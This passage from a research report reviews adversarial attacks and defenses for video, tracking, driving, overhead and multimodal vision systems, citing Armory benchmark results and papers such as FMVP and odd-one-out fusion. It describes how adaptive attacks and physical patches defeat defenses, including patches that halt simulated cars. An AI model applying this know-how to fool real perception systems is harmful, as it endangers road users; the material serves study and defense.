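where Iₜ(x, y) is the brightness of a pixel in frame t, (u, v) is its estimated motion, n is the number of pixels in a frame, and the sum covers all pixels and frames. Another term favors smooth motion. Before classifying a video, the defense changes each pixel by up to 12 brightness levels, over 20 small steps, to reduce the mismatch. The procedure resembles PGD, but it repairs the video and needs no labels.

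On UCF101, this raised accuracy under PGD with a limit of 8 from 11% to 74%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 87% to 84%. It also raised accuracy from 34% to 77% under an attack on a single frame and from 34% to 80% under a flickering attack.

Zhang and colleagues then tried adaptive attacks on 200 clips. Attacks whose noise had to leave the motion intact were weak, and even the undefended model classified 65% of clips correctly. An attack using the same gradient workaround that defeats compression did much better. It cut the defended model's accuracy to 21%, or 26% when the defense also checked motion backward and between distant frames. The DFOM fell from 0.83 to about 0.2.

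Newer defenses have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *FMVP* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces roughly half of a video's values with random noise to break up the attacker's pattern. A network then rebuilds the video in 10 to 20 steps. Its training gives more weight to broad shapes than to fine detail, where adversarial noise tends to be concentrated.

FMVP was tested on two collections of action clips, UCF101 and HMDB-51. "Robust accuracy" in these tests is the share of successfully attacked videos that regain the right label. Since the model had classified all of these videos correctly before the attack, this is effectively the DFOM. Versions of FMVP trained on the attack they faced restored 87.5% of videos after PGD and 89.5% after the Carlini and Wagner attack, but those attackers didn't account for the cleaning. Under DiffHammer, an adaptive attack on this type of defense,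 the best version restored 32%. That version had been trained on random noise rather than on a specific attack.

Temporal Shuffling, an older defense that reorders frames to disrupt the attack, fell from 72.5% under PGD to 5.5% under DiffHammer in the same tests. FMVP is an improvement, but about two-thirds of the adaptive attacks still succeeded against it.

### Tracking pedestrians past a poster

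GARD's tracking tests put the attacker's pattern on green panels in CARLA's simulated scenes. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022), a GARD study by Intel and MITRE, compared this method with two others. A pattern pasted directly onto an image stays bright even where the wall around it is in shadow. The green panel largely avoids this problem because the pattern gets the same color changes the panel underwent in the scene.

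The most realistic method loads the pattern into CARLA as a surface texture, so the simulator renders it like any other object. In Armory's tests, the pattern must stay the same throughout a video, but its apparent shape and position can change as the camera moves.

In the first tracking test, a model called GoTurn follows one pedestrian. The score is the overlap between its box and the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A perfect match scores 1. Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* gives these averages, with 20 videos in each set:

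| Videos | No attack | No attack, compressed | Attack | Attack, compressed | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Test set | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Compression restored little of the lost overlap, and on the test set it lowered overlap on unattacked videos by more than it raised overlap on attacked ones. With only 20 videos, a difference of a few hundredths could also be due to chance.

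The second test involves tracking several pedestrians. A detector, Faster R-CNN, finds people in each frame, and ByteTrack links the detections into a path for each person. The score, HOTA, is the geometric mean of detection accuracy and association accuracy, averaged over stricter and looser definitions of a match. Association accuracy measures whether the tracker keeps following the same person. Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* reports results for 20 development videos.

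The Robust DPatch attack lowered HOTA from 0.55 to 0.48. With JPEG compression as a defense, HOTA was 0.42 without the attack and 0.34 with it, for a DFOM of −2. The attack lowered HOTA by about as much with compression as without it.

The Adversarial Patch attack was much stronger, cutting HOTA to 0.32. It probably did better because its gradients account for the pattern's placement and color correction, which Robust DPatch can't do. The detection score fell from 0.49 to 0.18, while the association score fell only from 0.62 to 0.57, so a defense for this tracker would have to protect the detector first. Armory has no result for a defense against this attack, because its JPEG code didn't let gradients through.

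Liu and colleagues also tried a defense that uses motion across frames to remove the static background, including any poster on a wall, and leave the pedestrians. This worked in their example with a fixed camera, but when the camera moved slightly, the poster stayed in the picture. A camera on a moving car would be even harder to handle.

### From a wrong prediction to a wrong turn

Even a successful attack on a vision model may not make a car drive dangerously. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three complete driving systems from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. The attacker knew the weights of each system's vision model but could not inspect or change the rest of the software.

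Patches placed on a straight road brought all three systems to a stop. Patches meant to steer the car failed. They changed the paths predicted by the vision models in two of the systems, TCP and NEAT, but the cars stayed in their lanes. Both systems follow the direction of the next GPS point when the predicted path strays too far from it. With those GPS rules switched off, TCP left its lane, but NEAT still made the turn, probably because of the controller that converts its predicted path into steering. The rules alone made steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

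The study covered only two locations, and Wong and colleagues switched off realistic lighting on the patches, which made the attacks easier. The attacks also weren't designed to get around the GPS rules. Those rules check the car's direction, so they don't protect against an unnecessary stop, which can be dangerous in traffic. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes a similar attack that uses ART to design T-shirt patterns meant to make a driving system detect pedestrians as stop signs.

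### What had to change for video

Adversarial training was the most dependable of the image defenses when applied to video, but it required weaker attacks during training and a mix of attack types. Methods that clean the input needed networks that process many frames together, and they lost most of their benefit once attackers accounted for the cleaning.

Random noise, which worked well for speaker identification, barely helped against PGD in video tests by Zhang and colleagues, raising accuracy from 10.5% to 10.9%. It helped more against the single-frame attack, raising accuracy from 34% to 59%. However, Zhang's team had not trained the classifier on noisy videos, and that training was essential for audio. For tracking, Armory's published baselines cover only compression, so they don't show whether adversarial training would protect a tracker from a poster.

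## Did overhead imagery and extra sensors make systems harder to fool?

Satellites and aircraft photograph the ground from above, so the objects in their images look small and can face in any direction. An attacker usually can't edit the image file but could paint a roof or lay a pattern on the ground. Many such systems also carry radar or a depth sensor. In GARD's tests, which paired radar with optical images and color with depth, the second sensor mostly failed to reveal tampering with the first, even though paint hardly affects radar or depth sensors.

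### One camera overhead

RESISC45 contains 31,500 overhead images of 45 kinds of scene. Armory's test uses a "universal" attack, in which the attacker must prepare a single pattern in advance that works on any image. This imitates a physical attack, which an attacker can't tailor to each photograph.

The model classified 93% of unaltered images correctly. A faint universal perturbation over the whole image cut that to 6%, and a universal patch cut it to 23%, according to Armory. JPEG compression raised accuracy under the perturbation to 40%, a DFOM of 0.39, but lowered accuracy under the patch to 21%. The testers built both attacks using the undefended model, so an adaptive attacker would probably push accuracy under the perturbation below 40%.

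The xView test involves finding 62 kinds of object in satellite images. The detector was weak to begin with, scoring a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.284 without an attack, or 0.232 with compression. Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* gives these results under attack, for 100 images per row:

| Attack | Patch size in pixels | mAP, undefended | mAP with JPEG | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
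| Masked PGD | 50 × 50 | 0.142 | 0.139 | −0.02 |
| Masked PGD | 75 × 75 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.11 |
| Masked PGD | 100 × 100 | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.08 |
| Robust DPatch | 50 × 50 | 0.193 | 0.184 | −0.10 |
| Robust DPatch | 75 × 75 | 0.184 | 0.146 | −0.38 |
| Robust DPatch | 100 × 100 | 0.173 | 0.165 | −0.07 |

A 75-pixel square patch cut the detector's mAP by three-quarters, though it covers only about 6% of the smallest xView images and 2% of the largest. Compression raised mAP by 0.023 in that test but lowered it by 0.052 when there was no attack. As with video, compression removed faint noise but left a visible patch intact.

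### Radar with optical images

So2Sat pairs optical images with synthetic aperture radar, which sends out microwaves and records their reflections. The model sorts places into 17 "local climate zones", which describe how built-up or green an area is. It combines its radar and optical branches only in the last layer.

In Armory's *So2Sat Multimodal Image Classification Baseline Evaluation*, the accuracy of a classifier that used both radar and optical data fell from 58.3% to zero on 1,000 images when a patch covered 5% of either input. With compression, accuracy was 55.6% without an attack and still zero with one.

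The second sensor didn't help because ordinary training teaches a network to add up the evidence from both branches without checking whether they agree. An extreme value in one branch can then outweigh a normal value in the other. A consistency check would also have trouble, because a conflict between two inputs doesn't show which one is wrong. The test was digital, however, and an attacker on the ground might struggle to produce the required radar reflections.

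### Color with depth

The CARLA detection tests compare a detector that uses only color with one that also uses depth. They use the same kind of green panels as the tracking tests. The table shows mAP under Adversarial Patch, the stronger of two attacks, as reported in Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*.

| Scenes | Images | Sensors | No attack | Attack | mAP lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
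| Street level, development | 31 | Color | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Street level, development | 31 | Color and depth | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Street level, test | 20 | Color | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Street level, test | 20 | Color and depth | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Overhead, development | 20 | Color | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Overhead, development | 20 | Color and depth | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Overhead, test | 15 | Color | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
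| Overhead, test | 15 | Color and depth | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

In street-level images, the detector with depth scored higher under attack mainly because it already scored higher before the attack. The patch lowered both detectors' scores by almost the same amount. In overhead images, the two started nearly equal and depth gave some protection, but the detector with depth still lost most of its score. With so few images, small differences could be due to chance.

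Much of the drop in performance came from detecting objects that weren't there. In the street-level test set, the patch raised false detections per image from 4 to 43 with color alone, and from 1 to 23 with depth added. The share of real objects detected fell less, from 82% to 57% with color alone and from 94% to 75% with depth added.

The patch altered depth as well as color, so these tests don't isolate tampering with one sensor. In most of them, the patch could change depth readings by up to 3 meters, which a flat poster can't do. The overhead test set comes closest to an attack on color alone because it limited depth changes to 3 centimeters. The combined detector still lost two-thirds of its score on that set.

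Depth had appeared to help much more in an earlier round of tests, which Armory reported in January 2022. Medium-sized patches that altered only color cut mAP from 0.48 to 0.24 with color alone, but only from 0.58 to 0.56 with depth added. That round used 10 images per patch size and a version of Robust DPatch, the weaker attack, so the detector's apparent resistance may be due more to the attack than to the extra sensor.

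Compression worked better on the combined detector than on most other systems in Armory. On the street-level test set, it raised mAP under the stronger attack from 0.50 to 0.57, a DFOM of about 0.18, and lowered mAP by only 0.01 when there was no attack. On the overhead development set, the DFOM was 0.04.

Color appears to be the weak point of classifiers that combine color and depth. In *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) used ART to attack one such classifier, which recognizes household objects. A small PGD perturbation to the color data alone reduced accuracy to zero, while an attack on depth alone needed a much larger perturbation. Against patches on the color image, the combined classifier did only slightly better than an ordinary color classifier.

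To explain this, Zheng and colleagues compared the responses of the network's layers. Responses in the layers that processed depth were more alike than those in the layers that processed color. They took this as a sign that the network had learned a simpler, smoother function of depth, which small changes would disturb less. This explanation is a conjecture. Dropping color wouldn't solve the problem, because on one of their two datasets, accuracy was 40% with depth alone and 92% with both.

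Their defense rejects inputs that look unusual for the class the model assigns to them. It calculates

E(x) = ‖R(x) − C‖

where R(x) is the combined color and depth features of input x, and C is the average of those features over training examples of the predicted class. If E(x) exceeds a threshold, the system refuses to classify the input. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold to reject 10% of unaltered inputs. They then attacked the classifier and detector together, replacing the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve so that PGD had a usable gradient. The defense held up better than adversarial training, but a large enough perturbation still took accuracy to zero. Their scoring also counts every rejected attack as a success, although a robot or car that refuses to identify an object may still have a problem.

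### Finding the odd one out

With three inputs, two intact ones can expose the third. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, built a defense on this principle, with DARPA funding. In a single-source attack, the attacker changes one input, i, and leaves the others alone. The attack is the change δ that does the most damage within a limit ε:

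δ⁽ⁱ⁾ = arg max L(f(xᵢ + δ, x₋ᵢ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f is the model, xᵢ is the attacked input, x₋ᵢ stands for the other inputs, y is the right answer and L is the model's error.

They tested models on three tasks. On EPIC-Kitchens, the model uses the frames, optical flow and sound of a cooking video to identify the action. On KITTI, it uses a color image, a depth map from lidar and a depth map calculated from a pair of camera images to find the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in a street scene. On CMU-MOSI, it uses video, audio and text to judge whether a film reviewer's opinion is positive or negative.

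Ordinary fusion failed on all three. On EPIC-Kitchens, accuracy fell from 30% to zero whichever input the attacker chose. Averaging the outputs of three separate models did no better. Unlike a vote, an average depends on how high each score is, so one extreme wrong score can outweigh two moderate right ones. Noise designed to fool a single-input classifier also cut the combined model's accuracy to below 1%, so the attacker didn't need to know how the model combined its inputs.

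The defense adds two parts to an existing model. The first, an odd-one-out network, compares the features extracted from the inputs. For three inputs it produces four probabilities: one for each input being the altered one, and one for none being altered. The second part is a fusion layer with four small networks, three of which each ignore a different input, while the fourth uses them all. The layer combines their results as

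z = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃ + o₄e₄

where o₁ to o₃ are the probabilities that each input is altered, o₄ is the probability that none is, and e₁ to e₄ are the results of the corresponding small networks. If the odd-one-out network is confident that someone has altered the lidar data, almost all the weight goes to the result that ignores lidar.

Training starts from a model that already works on unaltered data, and its feature extractors stay fixed. For each training example, PGD attacks the whole defended model once through each input. The odd-one-out network learns to identify the altered input, and the fusion layer learns to give the right answer despite the attack. Only the part that combines the inputs is adversarially trained. That part made up about 3% of the model on KITTI but was larger than the feature extractors on EPIC-Kitchens, so the approach doesn't always save much computation.

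The table gives results under adaptive white-box attacks, as percent accuracy for EPIC-Kitchens and MOSI and percent average precision on cars for KITTI. The last column shows a model trained without the attacked input, whose score is roughly the best a perfect odd-one-out network could achieve.

| Task | Input attacked | Ordinary fusion | Best earlier defense | Odd-one-out | Attacked input left out |
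|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | Frames | 0.0 | 6.6 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | Optical flow | 0.0 | 14.3 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | Sound | 0.0 | 8.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| KITTI | Color | 14.3 | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| KITTI | Lidar depth | 1.6 | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| KITTI | Stereo depth | 3.6 | 41.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| MOSI | Audio | 56.9 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| MOSI | Video | 51.2 | 64.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
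| MOSI | Text | 39.5 | 59.4 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

On unaltered data, the defended models scored 31.4%, 90.6% and 82.0%, compared with 30.2%, 93.5% and 79.8% for ordinary fusion. For cars on KITTI, the DFOM was between 0.89 and 0.96, close to GARD's final target of 0.95.

The defense did best where the inputs overlapped most. On KITTI, where all three inputs show the shapes of the same objects, the odd-one-out network identified the altered input at least 93% of the time. On EPIC-Kitchens the rate was 73% to 89%, and the network raised a false alarm on a third of the unaltered examples. A cupboard door may close silently, for example, so sound and picture can disagree without any attack. On MOSI, much of the gain didn't depend on identifying the altered input. When Yang and colleagues replaced the odd-one-out network's output with random guesses, the model still scored 74.5% under the audio attack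 and 63.0% under the text attack.

The approach assumes that the attacker can reach only one input. Yang and colleagues argue that sensors rarely fail together if they are physically separate, but two of their three tasks don't meet that condition. KITTI's stereo depth map comes from camera images, and optical flow is computed from the same frames that supply the image input. Someone who tampers with what the camera records could therefore corrupt two of the three inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial noise disturbs optical flow. The defense might then discard the intact input because it doesn't match the other two.

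Yang and colleagues didn't test physical attacks or attacks on several inputs. Their method needs at least three inputs, so it doesn't fit So2Sat or CARLA's color and depth data. It also doesn't fit a typical vision-language model, which answers a written question about a picture. The question doesn't describe the picture, so checking one against the other can't reveal tampering.

The study was probably part of GARD, though its funding note gives only a DARPA grant number, HR11002020006. DARPA's award numbers for the program begin with HR0011, so the number in the note seems to have its 00 and 11 swapped. The corrected number, HR00112020006, would fall between two GARD awards listed in HigherGov, a database of government contracts: *HR00112020003*, for the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, and *HR00112020007*, for the University of Maryland.

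### Checks within a single camera's view

Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led a GARD team that looked for contradictions without adding sensors. Intel was the main contractor, and Georgia Tech received $1.3 million. Polo Chau, who led the university's side, had also led ShapeShifter, a 2018 project that made object detectors miss stop signs. The new defenses were to check three kinds of "coherence":

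- Spatial coherence concerns position. People who float in the air and overlap in odd ways are suspicious.
- Temporal coherence concerns change over time, such as an object that suddenly disappears and comes back.
- Semantic coherence concerns an object's parts. The team's UnMask method looks for the parts that an object of the predicted class should have, so a "bicycle" without wheels would fail the check.

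An attacker would have to pass all three checks at once, which should be harder than changing one label. There is little public evidence on how well this worked. Intel Labs' code repository contains trained models, tools for collecting CARLA data and the defenses the team submitted to GARD, but no scores. Liu and colleagues' motion-based defense, also partly Intel's work, needed a fixed camera. The simulation tools may prove more useful than the defenses. Intel's *Security in AI* demonstrates them as a way for developers to test models before deployment.

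### Newer cross-checks

Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, use a second sensor to decide when to distrust the first. Their small test car measures the distance to an obstacle with a depth camera and compares the result with lidar. If the two roughly agree, the camera's reading passes through unchanged. If they don't, the system shifts toward a repaired value:

output = (1 − w)d + wd′

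where d is the camera's reading, d′ is the repaired value, and w rises from 0 to 1 as the gap between camera and lidar grows. The repaired value comes mainly from a forecast based on earlier readings. Tsai and colleagues found lidar too noisy in their setup to replace the camera directly.

When the camera's data was strongly corrupted, the defense's typical error was 0.32, compared with 0.50 for the best method that used forecasting alone. The defense also helped the car stop more reliably in trials where a physical patch hid a stop sign. Without it, hiding the sign for half a second made the car fail in half of the trials, and hiding it for three seconds made the car fail every time.

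This design gets around the problem of having only two sensors by assuming the lidar is trustworthy. The distance tests used biased readings and blackouts rather than an attack designed to defeat the check. An adaptive attacker could keep the camera's error just below the level that triggers a repair, or interfere with the lidar too.

Evidence from real operations is even scarcer. In 2020, Georgia Tech knew of no real-world attacks on object detectors. In a presentation for SABER, a program to test the security of battlefield AI, DARPA (2025) still stated that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings".

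### Which image defenses still worked

Compression could be applied to radar or depth data with almost no changes, but it restored a useful share of the lost score only for street scenes with both color and depth data. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered data only slightly once Yang and colleagues limited it to the fusion stage. The Johns Hopkins speech team had similarly limited it to a denoiser.

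A system can leave out a suspicious input only if it has several sensors. Doing so doesn't make the model more robust to changes in any one input, so the feature extractors in Yang and colleagues' system remained as easy to fool as before. The defense works only if enough intact inputs remain to identify the altered one and do the task without it.
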